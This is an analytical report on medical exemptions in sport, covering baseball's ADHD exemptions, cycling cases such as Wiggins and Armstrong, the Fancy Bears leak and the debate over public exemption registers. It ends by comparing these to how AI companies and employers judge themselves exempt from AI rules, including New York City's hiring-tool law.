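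| Year | ADHD exemptions | Players | Share of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | 1,356 | 2.1% |
| 2007 | 103 | 1,354 | 7.6% |
| 2008 | 106 | 1,348 | 7.9% |
| 2013 | 119 | 1,200 to 1,350 | 8.8% to 9.9% |
| 2022 | 72 | 1,200 to 1,350 | 5.3% to 6.0% |
| 2025 | 54 | 1,200 to 1,350 | 4.0% to 4.5% |

The player numbers for 2006 and 2007 come from Major League Baseball, and those for 2008 come from Blum (2009), in *MLB*. For later years the table gives a range. The 30 clubs have 40 roster places each, or 1,200 in all, but players come and go during a season, so more than 1,200 are subject to testing over the year.

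Major League Baseball's *Independent program administrator issues annual report* (2013) gives the peak of 119, and its *Independent Program Administrator Issues Annual Report* (2025) gives the latest count. The league and the union suspended testing after the sport's drug programme expired with its labour agreement on 1 December 2026, according to Associated Press' *MLB, union suspend drug testing following lapse of agreement* (2026).

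A base-rate test is one way to judge these numbers. It compares the share of a group that claims a condition with the share expected to have it. Blum cites a US National Institute of Mental Health estimate that 3% to 5% of children have ADHD. Some people grow out of it, so the rate among adults should be no higher if doctors apply the same criteria. Among 1,350 players, 3% to 5% would be 41 to 68 people. The 2013 count is about 50 above the top of that range, and the 2025 count is near the middle. Not everyone with ADHD takes a stimulant, so the expected number of exemptions is somewhat lower.

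Gary Wadler, who chaired the WADA committee responsible for the banned list, told Blum that "there seems to be an epidemic of ADD in major league baseball". He said the sport "grew up on greenies", slang for amphetamines. Rob Manfred, then a baseball executive, replied that players were not comparable with the general population, because they were all male, were much younger and had far better access to medical care.

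Manfred's point about sex is good. If males are twice as likely as females to have ADHD, a 5% rate overall means about 6.7% among males, or 90 players out of 1,350. That would close nearly half the gap in 2013. The point about medical care is weaker, because the benchmark is an estimate of how many children have ADHD, diagnosed or not. Good doctors will find more of the players who have it, but they don't increase the number who do. Restless boys may also be more likely to become professional athletes, which would raise the expected number further.

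The jump in 2007 is harder to explain medically, because a developmental disorder doesn't become almost four times as common in a year. Some players probably sought a legal replacement for the banned amphetamines. Others may have already had ADHD but not yet applied for an exemption when the ban was new. According to *Over 100 major leaguers approved for ADD drugs* (Shaikin, 2010), a first positive test for a stimulant did not bring a suspension. A player with a genuine prescription therefore had less reason to apply quickly.

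Baseball tightened its procedure after the hearing. From 2008 an independent administrator had to approve every application, and new requests for ADHD drugs fell from 72 to 56. But the total number of exemptions did not fall. Shaikin reported 108 in 2009 and 105 in 2010. Either most of the earlier exemptions were genuine, or the administrator could not identify the false ones from the evidence players submitted. Wadler had recommended an independent panel of at least three doctors instead.

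The count began to fall after 2013, slowly at first. It was still 103 in 2017, according to Associated Press' *MLB boosts total of drug tests 25 percent*. By 2023 it had dropped to 61, the tenth annual fall in a row according to Newsday's *MLB, union say there was 1 positive test* (2023). Associated Press' *Exemptions for ADHD drugs in MLB drop to record-low 54* (2025) calls the latest count, 54, a record low, which is true only if one leaves out 2006.

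ADHD can hardly have become that much rarer among young men in 12 years, so the fall suggests that baseball granted too many exemptions in 2013, or that some players who need one now go without. It is hard to tell which, because the annual reports list the exemptions granted but not the applications refused. A little evidence supports the first explanation. If many players with ADHD were taking their drugs without permission, some should have failed tests, but stimulants led to discipline in no cases in 2025, compared with eight in 2013. However, players who were refused might have switched to a permitted drug or stopped treatment, and tests would not detect either.

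At the Tokyo Olympics, 0.39% of athletes had an exemption for a stimulant, about a tenth of baseball's rate in 2025 and far below 3%. Part of the gap must come from the rules and the calendar. Olympic athletes may take stimulants out of competition, so a rower can stop her medication before a regatta, whereas a baseball player has a game almost every day for six months. Doctors in many countries also diagnose ADHD less readily than American doctors do. Even so, the rate is so low that some Olympians with ADHD probably compete untreated because they never applied for an exemption or could not get one.

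## How have medical exemptions been abused?

Most evidence of abuse comes from individual cases, since counts of exemptions and medals cannot show whether a particular athlete needed the drug. The best documented cases are in professional cycling, where two official inquiries have questioned riders, doctors and managers. The quality of this evidence varies a lot. One champion has admitted that a document was false, another denies doing anything wrong, and some other claims are only suspicions.

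### A stronger drug than the illness needs

An athlete with a genuine illness can ask for a stronger drug than they need and time the treatment to a big race. This is hard to detect because the diagnosis is correct. The TUE committee has to decide whether a milder drug would have been enough.

The British cyclist Bradley Wiggins, who has asthma and allergies, received three exemptions to use triamcinolone, a powerful glucocorticoid. They covered the 2011 and 2012 Tours de France and the 2013 Giro d'Italia. He won the 2012 Tour, and he received the exemption for it four days before the start, according to the BBC's *Sir Bradley Wiggins & Team Sky ‘crossed ethical line’*. The public learned of the exemptions in September 2016, when Russian hackers published them.

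Triamcinolone reduces inflammation, but some riders have also used it to lose fat. Losing fat helps in the mountains, where speed depends largely on power per kilogram of body weight. *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale* (Marty, Nicholson and Haas, 2015) presents the findings of an independent commission on doping that the UCI set up in 2014. A doctor told the commission that a rider who used such drugs to lose 4 kg in four weeks would gain 7% in power-to-weight ratio. That is correct for a rider who starts at 61 kg and loses no power. For a rider who starts at 70 kg, about Wiggins's racing weight, the gain would be 6%.

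Some evidence from trials suggests that these drugs improve performance. In studies cited in *Anti-doping Policy, Therapeutic Use Exemption and Medication Use in Athletes with Asthma*, people who took corticosteroids by mouth or another systemic route could exercise for longer at 70% to 75% of their maximum oxygen uptake. David Millar, a former professional cyclist who served a two-year doping ban, used triamcinolone three times, once for a medical reason and twice to ride faster. He wrote that he had never been lighter in his career, yet he didn't lose power.

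The UK House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee concluded in *Combatting doping in sport* (2018) that Wiggins's team, Team Sky, had used triamcinolone to prepare him, and possibly the riders supporting him, for the 2012 Tour. The committee believed the purpose was to improve his power-to-weight ratio, not to treat a medical need. It accepted that this did not violate WADA's code, but said it crossed an ethical line the team had drawn for itself.

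Much of the MPs' evidence came from people they did not name. One source said that Wiggins and a small group of riders had trained apart from the rest of the team and had all used corticosteroids to lose weight. A former senior member of the team said that staff never discussed how serious Wiggins's allergies were at their regular reviews of riders. Shane Sutton, who had coached Wiggins, wrote to the MPs that "what Brad was doing was unethical but not against the rules".

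The MPs also suggested that Wiggins might have received triamcinolone up to nine times in four years, but the evidence for that number is weak. Team Sky had told them that its riders received fewer than ten ampoules between 2010 and 2013, and the team's doctor, Richard Freeman, could recall treating only one rider with the drug. Nine is therefore the highest number consistent with those two statements, and the exemptions account for only three of the nine.

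Wiggins said, "I strongly refute the claim that any drug was used without medical need." He had earlier argued that the treatment only put him back on a level playing field with his rivals. Team Sky also rejected the finding and complained that the MPs had published an anonymous and potentially malicious claim without presenting evidence or giving the team a chance to respond.

UK Anti-Doping had investigated a separate allegation that Wiggins received triamcinolone without an exemption at the end of a race in June 2011. It brought no charges. Nobody could produce a record of the contents of a medical package that a British Cycling coach had carried to the race, and Freeman had kept Wiggins's medical records, without a back-up, on a laptop that was stolen in 2014. Freeman had said that the package contained a legal decongestant. The MPs found no reliable evidence for that, but they could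 not say that it contained triamcinolone either. Wiggins disputes the official criticism of him, and no misconduct has been proved.

Whether the exemptions were improper depends largely on whether a milder treatment would have worked. Brian Lipworth, a professor of respiratory medicine, said that it would be "utterly bonkers" to prescribe drugs like triamcinolone for asthma, because many alternatives were just as effective and had less severe side effects. Another expert told the MPs that about 70% of Britain's Olympic swimmers had asthma, but none needed an exemption because their asthma was well managed. If a milder treatment would also have worked for Wiggins, his applications failed the test of alternatives and the UCI should have refused them. But these experts were speaking about asthma in general, and only his medical file could show whether it would have worked for him.

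The MPs thought that the people assessing medical need had focused too much on an athlete's peak condition and too little on normal health. Sutton gave an example of this thinking when he told the BBC that if a rider was 95% ready and an exemption could get him to 100%, "of course you would in them days". A team can sincerely regard that as treatment, because the rider does have a minor injury or illness. The UCI responded that the MPs' conclusions reinforced its own concerns about the potential abuse of exemptions, particularly for corticosteroids.

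### Paperwork written after the test

The American cyclist Lance Armstrong gave 15 samples during the 1999 Tour de France, and four tested positive for corticosteroids. The rules at the time banned these drugs but allowed some uses, such as skin creams, inhalers and local injections, which a rider could prove with a prescription. The rider also had to declare the drug on the form when he was tested. If he did not, the test counted as positive even if he later produced a medical certificate.

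The form for Armstrong's first positive test, on 4 July, listed his medicines as "néant", French for "nothing". According to witnesses interviewed by Marty and colleagues, senior UCI officials then contacted Armstrong's entourage and advised them to produce a medical certificate. The UCI received a prescription for a corticosteroid cream dated 3 July, but it described the treatment in the past tense, stating that the rider "has been using" the cream on 2 and 3 July. The UCI accepted the prescription, and Armstrong avoided a penalty.

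Several people told the commission that Armstrong's prescription was written after the test, and he confirmed this in a television interview, which makes his the clearest of the cycling cases. The UCI was also at fault, because under its own rule even a genuine certificate would have arrived too late.

After a positive test, a doctor knows which drug to explain and can choose an illness that would justify it. Retroactive exemptions still carry this risk. In its guidance, WADA asks doctors for "full and clear documentation of the medical incident". Records from a hospital with no connection to the team are probably the best protection, because a team doctor cannot easily rewrite them.

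### An illness that earlier doping may have caused

Anabolic steroids can suppress the body's production of testosterone, which doesn't always recover when the user stops taking them. WADA's fourth criterion rules out an exemption for a deficiency that began this way, because the exemption would let the athlete go on benefiting from a drug he should never have taken.

The criterion is hard to apply because a blood test shows that testosterone is low but not why. Age, head injuries and severe dieting can all lower it, and the last two are common among fighters. Past steroid use can also lower it, but if an athlete was never caught, the committee has only his word that he did not take steroids.

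This problem arose in mixed martial arts, a combat sport outside WADA's system in which state athletic commissions license many of the major fights. Nevada's commission granted some fighters exemptions for testosterone until 2014. People suspected that past steroid use had caused some of the fighters' testosterone deficiencies, but an exemption alone does not prove that about any fighter. Ending the exemptions meant that the commission no longer had to establish what had caused a deficiency. It also meant refusing a fighter whose body had stopped making testosterone because of cancer treatment, however good his evidence.

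No athlete had an exemption for testosterone at the five Olympic Games that Vernec and Healy studied. Abuse of this kind therefore seems to depend heavily on which body decides whether to grant the exemption.

### Willing doctors and lenient officials

An athlete applying for a medical exemption needs a doctor's support and an official's approval, but can choose the doctor. One rider who had doped told Marty and colleagues that someone had advised him to claim he had tendonitis and ask for triamcinolone. He had no trouble obtaining the exemption. David Millar said that an unscrupulous rider and doctor could exaggerate symptoms or make them up.

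Team doctors may also come under pressure. The anonymous former member of Team Sky told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that managers had pressed the medical staff hard in 2012 to provide more "proactive" support. Sutton and the team's principal, David Brailsford, had said that the medical staff decided on treatment. Without medical records or named witnesses, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

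Athletes can rarely choose which official decides their case, but a lenient governing body helps everyone who applies to it. The French rider Laurent Brochard became world champion in 1997 and then tested positive for lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. According to books by two former members of his team's staff, he had not declared a medical reason on the form, and the UCI accepted a backdated certificate. The UCI did not dispute the backdating, and its president, Hein Verbruggen, defended the decision in a 1999 magazine interview, asking, "And even if it is backdated, what does that change?"

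Marty and colleagues found many examples of the UCI's leaders protecting Armstrong, but no evidence for allegations that he had paid the UCI to hide a positive test. The leaders saw him as the star who could revive cycling after a doping scandal. Even without a bribe, a governing body that wants to protect its sport's image has a reason to accept a weak excuse from a champion.

Mario Zorzoli, the UCI doctor who approved Chris Froome's exemption in 2014, had also approved all three of Wiggins's exemptions on his own. (The MPs' report describes him as a WADA doctor.) Pat McQuaid, who succeeded Verbruggen as president, recalled Zorzoli telling him that some riders took corticosteroids during major races under exemptions Zorzoli did not think were genuine. The conversation was private, and McQuaid's account does not identify the riders or show who approved their applications. If his account is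 accurate, the UCI's medical adviser suspected abuse at a time when a single doctor could approve a request.

### Use that needs no exemption

WADA bans glucocorticoids only in competition, so a rider can receive an injection during a training camp without applying for permission. The benefit can last into the race, as the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee reported that triamcinolone has an effect for two to four weeks. Wiggins told the committee in writing that he had received the drug on other occasions out of competition, when he did not need an exemption. This was within the rules, and he says all his treatment had a medical reason.

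The gap works like a carve-out, because the rule does not apply for a whole period of the athlete's year. Nobody reviews treatment given in that period or keeps a central record of how many athletes receive it. Brailsford told the MPs that he did not know of Wiggins receiving any such treatment, but that he would not have asked the medical department about it.

Whether a rider needed an exemption also used to depend on how they took the drug. In competition, an injection into a muscle required one but an injection into a joint did not. A laboratory told the 2015 commission that it was difficult to determine from a sample whether a rider had used a permitted route. Since January 2022, WADA has banned all injections of glucocorticoids in competition. Riders can therefore no longer excuse a positive test by claiming that the drug was injected into a joint during competition, but the change did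 not stop injections between races.

Some teams had already adopted a stricter rule voluntarily. Members of the Mouvement Pour un Cyclisme Crédible, an association of cycling teams, rest a rider for at least eight days after a corticosteroid injection into a joint. The advantage of a rest period is that nobody has to decide whether the rider is honest. But if the drug's effect lasts two to four weeks, eight days is too short to remove the benefit. A rider with a genuine injury also loses eight days of racing.

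The MPs wanted WADA to ban corticosteroids completely. This would deal with injections in training, but doctors also use these drugs for many ordinary illnesses. A complete ban with exemptions would lead to many more applications, and probably to more exemptions being wrongly granted and wrongly refused. A ban without exemptions would deny treatment to athletes who need it.

### What insiders told the 2015 commission

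Marty and colleagues interviewed 174 people, including riders, team staff, officials and scientists. Some said that teams systematically exploited exemptions and even made them part of their performance programmes. One team doctor believed that exemptions were regularly abused, especially those for corticosteroids. Another doctor said that several members of one team had used these drugs to lose weight in support of a leader who won a major race. They also heard of abuse in women's cycling, where some riders arrived at registration with thick folders of exemption documents.

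One rider estimated that 90% of exemptions were for improving performance. The report does not explain how the rider arrived at this number, and there is good reason to distrust it. When the commission asked how many professionals were still doping, one person said 90% and another about 20%. Marty and colleagues thought people might define doping differently. "Improving performance" is just as vague, since it could also cover treating a painful tendon in order to finish a race.

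The commission's evidence also had limits. It could not compel anyone to speak, and it could punish a false statement only if the person who made it held a UCI licence. About 15% of the interviewees, or roughly 26 people, were riders or former riders. No rider volunteered an admission of doping, except some who were already banned and hoped for a shorter ban. The commission kept its interviews confidential, so outsiders can't check what the witnesses said.

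On his website, verbruggen.ch, Verbruggen dismissed most of the commission's account of anti-doping during his presidency as hearsay. He had an interest in discrediting it, and he was writing about a different part of the report. His objection still carries some weight against the anonymous claims about exemptions, but much less against the Armstrong case, which rests on documents and Armstrong's own admission.

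The UCI registered at least 550 exemptions between 2008 and 2014, and 368 of them went to riders who had only one. A rider with a chronic illness would often need to renew, so many of these 368 were probably for short-term treatment. The riders could have had an infection or an injury, but the pattern would be the same if they were seeking an advantage in a single big race.

Riders and team staff also told the commission that exemptions were much easier to abuse than the system they replaced, in which a rider declared any corticosteroids at the time of a test. That is surprising, because a declaration needed nobody's approval. One reason may be that declarations attracted attention. Most teams had someone, usually the doctor, who made sure that not too many riders declared the drugs at once. A rider with an approved exemption no longer had to worry about how a declaration would look.

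### Why belief in abuse does not measure it

Qvarfordt, Svedsäter and colleagues (2024), in *Para sport and anti-doping*, surveyed 66 Swedish Para athletes, 71% of those they invited. They asked whether it was unfair that athletes could get an exemption to use banned substances for medical reasons. 21.9% found it unfair and 60.9% did not, corresponding to 14 and 39 people out of 64. Only 11 of the 66 had ever received an exemption.

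The question was about the principle of exemptions, not how committees apply it, so the majority's answer is weak support for Qvarfordt and colleagues' reading of it as a sign that athletes think the process is fair. An athlete who believes that a diabetic should have insulin could still think that half of all exemptions are dishonest, and one who thinks nobody should compete on a banned drug could still trust every committee. The study also cites interviews that address the process more directly, though they still record opinions. In these, Para athletes from Germany and Britain were particularly distrustful of the exemption process.

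Athletes rarely see their rivals' medical files, so their beliefs depend on rumour, news reports and a few cases they know of. If 50 cyclists are all thinking of the same famous rider, a survey will count 50 people who believe abuse occurs, even though there may be only one case or none. Surveys can also miss abuse, because a doctor who invents a convincing illness may arouse no suspicion.

These beliefs can do harm even if they are wrong. The review of asthma treatment warns that the stigma may discourage athletes from disclosing their diagnosis or using prescribed medicine, because they fear being called cheats. It also suggests that reports about famous athletes could encourage others to misuse the same drugs.

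### How often exemptions are improper

The number of exemptions recorded in ADAMS, WADA's database, rose from 636 in 2013 to 2,175 in 2016. WADA officials said that applications had not increased and that anti-doping organisations had begun to enter more of their exemptions in the database, so the rise may not reflect growing abuse.

*Summer Olympic sports and female athletes* (Buisson, Brooker and colleagues, 2023) examined drug tests on women from 2013 to 2022. French testers found banned substances 95 times in 12,932 samples, and medical exemptions covered 23 of these findings, including half of the 42 for glucocorticoids. In Australia and New Zealand, exemptions covered 5 of 30 findings in 10,799 samples. The true numbers are probably higher, because a laboratory may ask whether an athlete has an exemption before it confirms a suspicious result, and stop testing if she does. The study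 did not examine whether the athletes deserved their exemptions.

Anonymous surveys can uncover behaviour that tests miss. Davoren, Rulison and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,398 American athletes for *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*. Between 6.5% and 9.2% reported using a banned substance or method in the previous year, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. But the researchers told athletes to leave out any use covered by an exemption, so someone who had faked an illness to get an exemption could truthfully answer "no" and be left out of these figures.

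The documented cases prove that exemptions have been abused, and the testimony suggests that abuse was not rare in cycling. But none of these studies measures how often exemptions are improper.

A survey could ask athletes whether they had ever exaggerated their symptoms, but it would need to focus on those who had received exemptions. At the Olympic rate of 0.9%, a sample the size of Davoren and colleagues' would include only about 13 people with a current exemption. Researchers would also have to persuade athletes that an honest answer could not be traced to them. WADA could more easily recheck randomly chosen files, but this would not catch an athlete whose doctor had invented a convincing medical history.

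## Does publishing exemptions prevent abuse?

There is too little evidence to tell whether publishing exemptions prevents abuse. WADA's rules forbid anti-doping bodies from publishing athletes' names, and the totals that some bodies publish do not show whether publication has reduced abuse. Publicity has exposed a few doubtful exemptions, but it has also revealed the illnesses of many athletes not shown to have done anything wrong.

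### Four levels of openness

| Level | Who has access | What they see | Use in sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | The TUE committee, its outside experts and the staff on the case | The full medical file | Every application |
| Shared database | Anti-doping bodies with authority over the athlete | The decision and, for some of them, the medical file | Compulsory under WADA's rules |
| Published totals | Everyone | Numbers by sport, drug class or diagnosis | Voluntary |
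| Published names | Everyone | Who has an exemption, and for which drug | Only through leaks or the athlete's own choice |

WADA's 2027 standard requires committee members, experts and staff to keep everything in an application confidential, including the name of the athlete's doctor. The athlete herself can publish her exemption. She can also stop an organisation from obtaining her health records, but it will then treat her application as withdrawn.

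Any organisation that can test an athlete or handle a doping case against her learns of the decision on her exemption. Only WADA, her national organisation, her federation and the organisers of an event she wants to enter can open the medical evidence in ADAMS, WADA's database. Each organisation must publish its application process and form, but the standard does not require it to publish how many exemptions it grants.

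The 2023 standard lets organisations use an athlete's information only to judge her application and to pursue possible doping cases. From 2027 they may also use it "to evaluate the TUE program", which includes looking for trends. A federation could check whether one doctor's patients apply unusually often, or whether exemptions for a particular drug often begin just before major races. But the article does not require federations to look for such trends or to publish what they find.

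### The Fancy Bears leak

In July 2016 an independent report for WADA described how the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics. Sports bodies then excluded about 111 Russian athletes from the Rio Games. That September, a group calling itself the Fancy Bears' Hack Team began publishing other athletes' medical exemptions.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the group was a front for Russian military intelligence. Prosecutors allege that intelligence officers first sent deceptive emails to anti-doping staff. Two officers then allegedly travelled to Rio and broke into Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials were using. They captured an IOC official's login details and used them to enter an ADAMS account, but did not compromise the wider database. These charges are not findings of guilt.

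The group eventually released private or medical information about roughly 250 athletes from almost 30 countries. It altered some of WADA's documents and contacted about 186 reporters to promote the material. NBC Sports lists the gymnast Simone Biles, the tennis player Venus Williams and the cyclists Bradley Wiggins and Chris Froome among those exposed. The fourth batch covered 26 athletes, including the tennis player Rafael Nadal (RNZ, 2016). The fifth covered 41 and revealed that the golfer Patrick Reed took medication for ADHD, according to The Irish Times' *Olympic cyclist Fabian Cancellara named in latest data leak*.

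DW's *WADA slams Russia over hack attack* quotes an IOC spokeswoman as saying that the athletes named had not violated any anti-doping rules in Rio. That was a fair defence against the charge of doping, but it could not show that they deserved their exemptions, because an athlete who obtains an exemption by exaggerating symptoms will usually appear to have followed the rules too.

The UCI already knew about Wiggins's three exemptions for triamcinolone because it had approved them. The leak let everyone else see that each one came just before one of cycling's three-week Grand Tours. Doctors, former riders and Members of Parliament could then ask why he had needed so strong a drug at those times.

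The leak did not give a full answer because it left out some of the evidence behind the diagnosis. Bloodworth, Cox and McNamee object in *What to do with the TUE process* that the MPs inferred an intention to enhance performance without presenting Wiggins's medical records. They also argue that the officials who granted the exemptions must have thought any extra enhancement highly unlikely. This second argument is weaker because a single doctor had approved all three exemptions. Wiggins denies cheating.

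For most of the others, the leak disclosed a medical treatment and led to no finding of abuse. An athlete cannot make a diagnosis private again once newspapers have printed it. Prosecutors allege that the hackers also wanted to damage reputations by falsely presenting legitimate treatment as doping. It is unclear how much damage they did.

The hackers' version was harder to rebut because sport had published so little of its own data. In a press release on the website of WAKO, the international kickboxing federation, WADA's medical director admitted that the share of elite athletes with exemptions had been "a matter of speculation" (WAKO, 2020). WADA's first study of five Olympic Games, which found that fewer than 1% of athletes had exemptions, appeared almost four years after the leak.

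### What followed the leak

The leak is the closest sport has come to testing full publication, but it was a poor test. The athletes had applied believing their files would stay secret, so the leak could not have deterred them. It might have deterred later applicants who feared another hack. A permanent public register would probably be a stronger deterrent, because all applicants would know in advance that their names would be published.

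Any major change in the rules is hard to trace to the leak. The UCI points out that it strengthened the rules for its committee in 2014 and an independent commission raised concerns about exemptions in 2015. After the MPs reported in 2018, the UCI said it would consider further improvements, according to Cyclingnews' *UCI to consider TUE improvements after Select Committee's report*. WADA banned all glucocorticoid injections in competition from 2022, but the ban came more than five years after the leak and may have had other causes.

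The 2014 reform is better evidence that publicity can work. The UCI promised to send every decision through its committee only after a newspaper revealed how Froome had obtained his exemption. The useful information was about the procedure, and the UCI could have disclosed how many exemptions a single doctor had approved without naming any rider.

The number of applications does not show whether publication prevents abuse either. The exemptions recorded in ADAMS rose in 2016, but most of that year came before the leak, and WADA officials attributed the rise to better record-keeping. The International Testing Agency (ITA) has published figures only from 2019 onwards, all after the leak. Cycling's exemptions had already fallen from 97 in 2010 to 13 in 2015, before the leak, according to the UCI's yearly figures. The further fall to 10 in 2018 is too small to show that the leak had any effect.

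A better test would compare requests for different drugs. If the fear of exposure deterred only dishonest applicants, requests for steroids before big races should have fallen while requests for insulin stayed level. A fall in both would suggest some athletes with a real need had stopped applying. WADA should have the records to check this for the years when reporting was reasonably complete.

### Totals without names

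Baseball has published yearly totals for much longer. *2025 Public Report of Major League Baseball’s Joint Drug Prevention and Treatment* (Martin, 2025) lists 57 exemptions by diagnosis: 54 for ADHD and one each for high blood pressure, a sleep disorder and hormone function.

Exemptions for ADHD have fallen by more than half since 2013, but this evidence doesn't show that publication caused the fall. Newspapers were already printing the totals in 2009, and the number was higher in 2013 than in 2009. If publicity was responsible, it took several years to have any effect. Stricter criteria, or a stricter reading of the same criteria, could also have caused the fall, and there is no similar league that kept its totals secret to compare with.

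Published totals are also more likely to influence the people who grant exemptions than those who want them. A player with a false diagnosis adds one to a count of about 50 and cannot be identified from it. But the administrator who approves the exemptions may have to explain why the rate is twice what doctors would expect. That pressure could reduce abuse, but it could also lead an administrator to refuse players with a good case in order to keep the total down.

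The ITA opened a public dashboard in March 2026. It shows 3,528 applications over seven years, of which the ITA approved 2,361 and rejected 75, according to Athletics Illustrated (2026). Another 903 were withdrawn or unnecessary. The ITA therefore rejected about 3% of the applications it either approved or rejected.

Such figures are easy to misread. Triathlon Magazine's *Opening the Black Box* reports that applications from triathlon and related sports rose from one in 2023 to 34 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. They rose mainly because Ironman, which organises long-distance races, handed its exemptions to the ITA in 2023 and World Triathlon did the same in 2024. The dashboard doesn't give the number of athletes in each sport, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. Russia's figures, which Athletics Illustrated also reports, have the same problem. Applications there rose from 78 in 2022 to 204 in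 2025, which could reflect more abuse, more athletes who need to apply, or better knowledge of the rules.

Even the number of approvals can cause confusion. Slowtwitch's *Privacy Matters* reported that the ITA had approved 28 of the 78 triathlon applications. Triathlon Magazine put the figure at 54 because it included exemptions that another body had granted and the ITA had recognised. The ITA had refused only one application, but a reader who saw only the lower figure might think that most had failed.

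The ITA does not break its exemption totals down by country because the numbers are so small that readers might identify individual athletes. This precaution is sensible, but outsiders would need a breakdown by country to spot a lenient national committee. One compromise would be to combine several years of data and publish a country's rate only when it covers enough athletes.

An anonymous entry can still identify an athlete when it is the only one of its kind in a sport. The dashboard showed a single refusal in triathlon, and the American triathlete Jocelyn McCauley recognised it as hers. She had applied for a drug for fertility treatment after repeated miscarriages, and she chose to say so publicly. Anyone who already knew that a panel had turned her down could also have recognised the refusal as hers.

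### The argument over a public register

The dashboard did not satisfy the professional triathlete Sam Laidlow, who called for all exemptions to be public. The idea has had supporters outside triathlon for years. After the leak, Dimeo (2016) suggested in *Black and white anti-doping fight nears stalemate* that "total transparency" might work. Bloodworth and colleagues report that David Brailsford, who ran Wiggins's team, also proposed a fully transparent process.

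The best argument for a public register is that it would inform rivals, who have the strongest reason to use the information. If an athlete could see that an opponent had received exemptions for the same strong steroid before three major races, she could ask WADA to review them. A team doctor might also hesitate to exaggerate an illness if other doctors could see what he had requested.

The philosopher Pike goes further and wants athletes to help decide which exemptions to allow. As Bloodworth and colleagues explain, he doubts that doctors can predict whether a drug will only restore an athlete's health or also improve her performance. If he is right, granting an exemption partly means deciding how much possible advantage is fair, and physicians have no special authority on that question. But athletes who vote on a rival's treatment have a conflict of interest. It would be safer to consult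 them on the general criteria than on individual cases.

Bloodworth and colleagues oppose a public register, as they did in a 2017 paper. They argue that it would invade athletes' privacy in a way that people in other occupations do not have to accept. Making the register voluntary would not solve the problem, because once some athletes had published their exemptions, anyone who refused would seem to have something to hide.

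Opponents could also exploit what they learned from published exemptions. Bloodworth and colleagues mention the tennis player Pete Sampras, who reportedly guarded his medical conditions closely for this reason. A player who knows that her opponent has asthma might try to prolong rallies. Healthy athletes would have no such weakness to disclose, so a rule meant to make competition fairer would put ill athletes at a new disadvantage.

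A single public entry could reveal that an athlete is having fertility treatment. The Swiss triathlete Aneta Grabmüller Soldati received an exemption for letrozole, which can help women conceive but can also mask doping. She wrote that her federation and sponsors would have learned from a public register that she was trying to become pregnant, before she knew whether the treatment would work. McCauley told Slowtwitch that she could not have prepared for the 2025 Ironman world championship, where she finished seventh, if her application had been public.

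Some athletes might go without treatment to avoid having an exemption published. *Anti-doping Policy, Therapeutic Use Exemption and Medication Use in Athletes with Asthma* cites reports that athletes already avoid applying for exemptions they need. Poor treatment can be dangerous for someone with severe asthma. But the review also suggests that more openness about medication could reduce the stigma. That seems plausible if exemptions became a familiar part of sport, but the first athletes on a register would bear most of the risk.

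A register of names seems a poor way to find improper exemptions. It would expose every honest applicant but omit the medical evidence that outsiders need to tell honest applications from dishonest ones. Including that evidence would be a far worse invasion of privacy. Bloodworth and colleagues prefer audits, and would monitor athletes' profiles over time, as anti-doping bodies already do with blood values. An auditor can read the whole file without publishing any of it. The auditor should not work for the body that granted the exemption, since the UCI's own officials knew about the weaknesses in its system for years.

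### If the applicant were a company

Most of these objections are much weaker when the applicant is a company. In sport, the name of the drug alone can reveal an athlete's diagnosis or her plans to have a child. A company has no medical privacy, and publishing its research exemption reveals nothing intimate about its staff.

Stigma would also do less harm in AI than in sport. An athlete who fears being called a cheat may leave an illness untreated, whereas a company that fears bad publicity can usually comply with the rule, which may be expensive but rarely makes the public less safe. However, some exemptions protect other people, such as emergency permission to use a diagnostic system in hospitals, and patients could suffer if embarrassment stopped a company from applying.

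The concern about rivals does apply to AI. An application could describe an unreleased product or a security flaw that an attacker could use. But companies also have a reason to exaggerate how much they need to keep secret. In a letter about Canada's rules on releasing data from drug trials, campaigners including Health Action International (2017) accused drug companies of suppressing information by "inappropriately labelling it 'confidential'". The letter is advocacy and doesn't measure how often this happens. Still, regulators will find claims of confidentiality hard to judge because a company knows more about its products than they do.

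A regulator could often avoid the problem by publishing the company's name, the exemption it relies on and the dates, while keeping the technical file confidential. Anonymous totals would be less useful than in sport because few companies build the most capable AI models, and readers could learn little from a count of two or three about whether any of them deserved an exemption. The confidential files would still need strong protection, since the hackers in Rio got into ADAMS with one official's login details.

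## What happens when AI companies judge themselves exempt, and when they must apply?

Companies that judge themselves exempt from AI rules rarely leave evidence that others can check. The best record comes from the US federal government, whose agencies must publish lists of the AI they use. In their 2025 lists, agencies excused 110 uses from safety requirements by deciding that they did not apply. Agencies could also have requested formal waivers, but reporters who searched the lists for them could name only one in use.

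### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023, so it has a record of enforcement. An employer that uses an automated tool to hire or promote people must commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

The law covers a tool only if its output will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives an AI score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a work sample 30% needs an audit. It no longer needs one if it raises the interview to 40% and cuts the work sample to 20%. Only the employer knows the weights, and it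 doesn't have to tell anyone that it has decided the law does not apply.

A job applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no AI, uses a tool that it considers outside the law, or is breaking the law. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, has a title that fits this problem, because researchers who count missing audits can't tell how many of them are violations.

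In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

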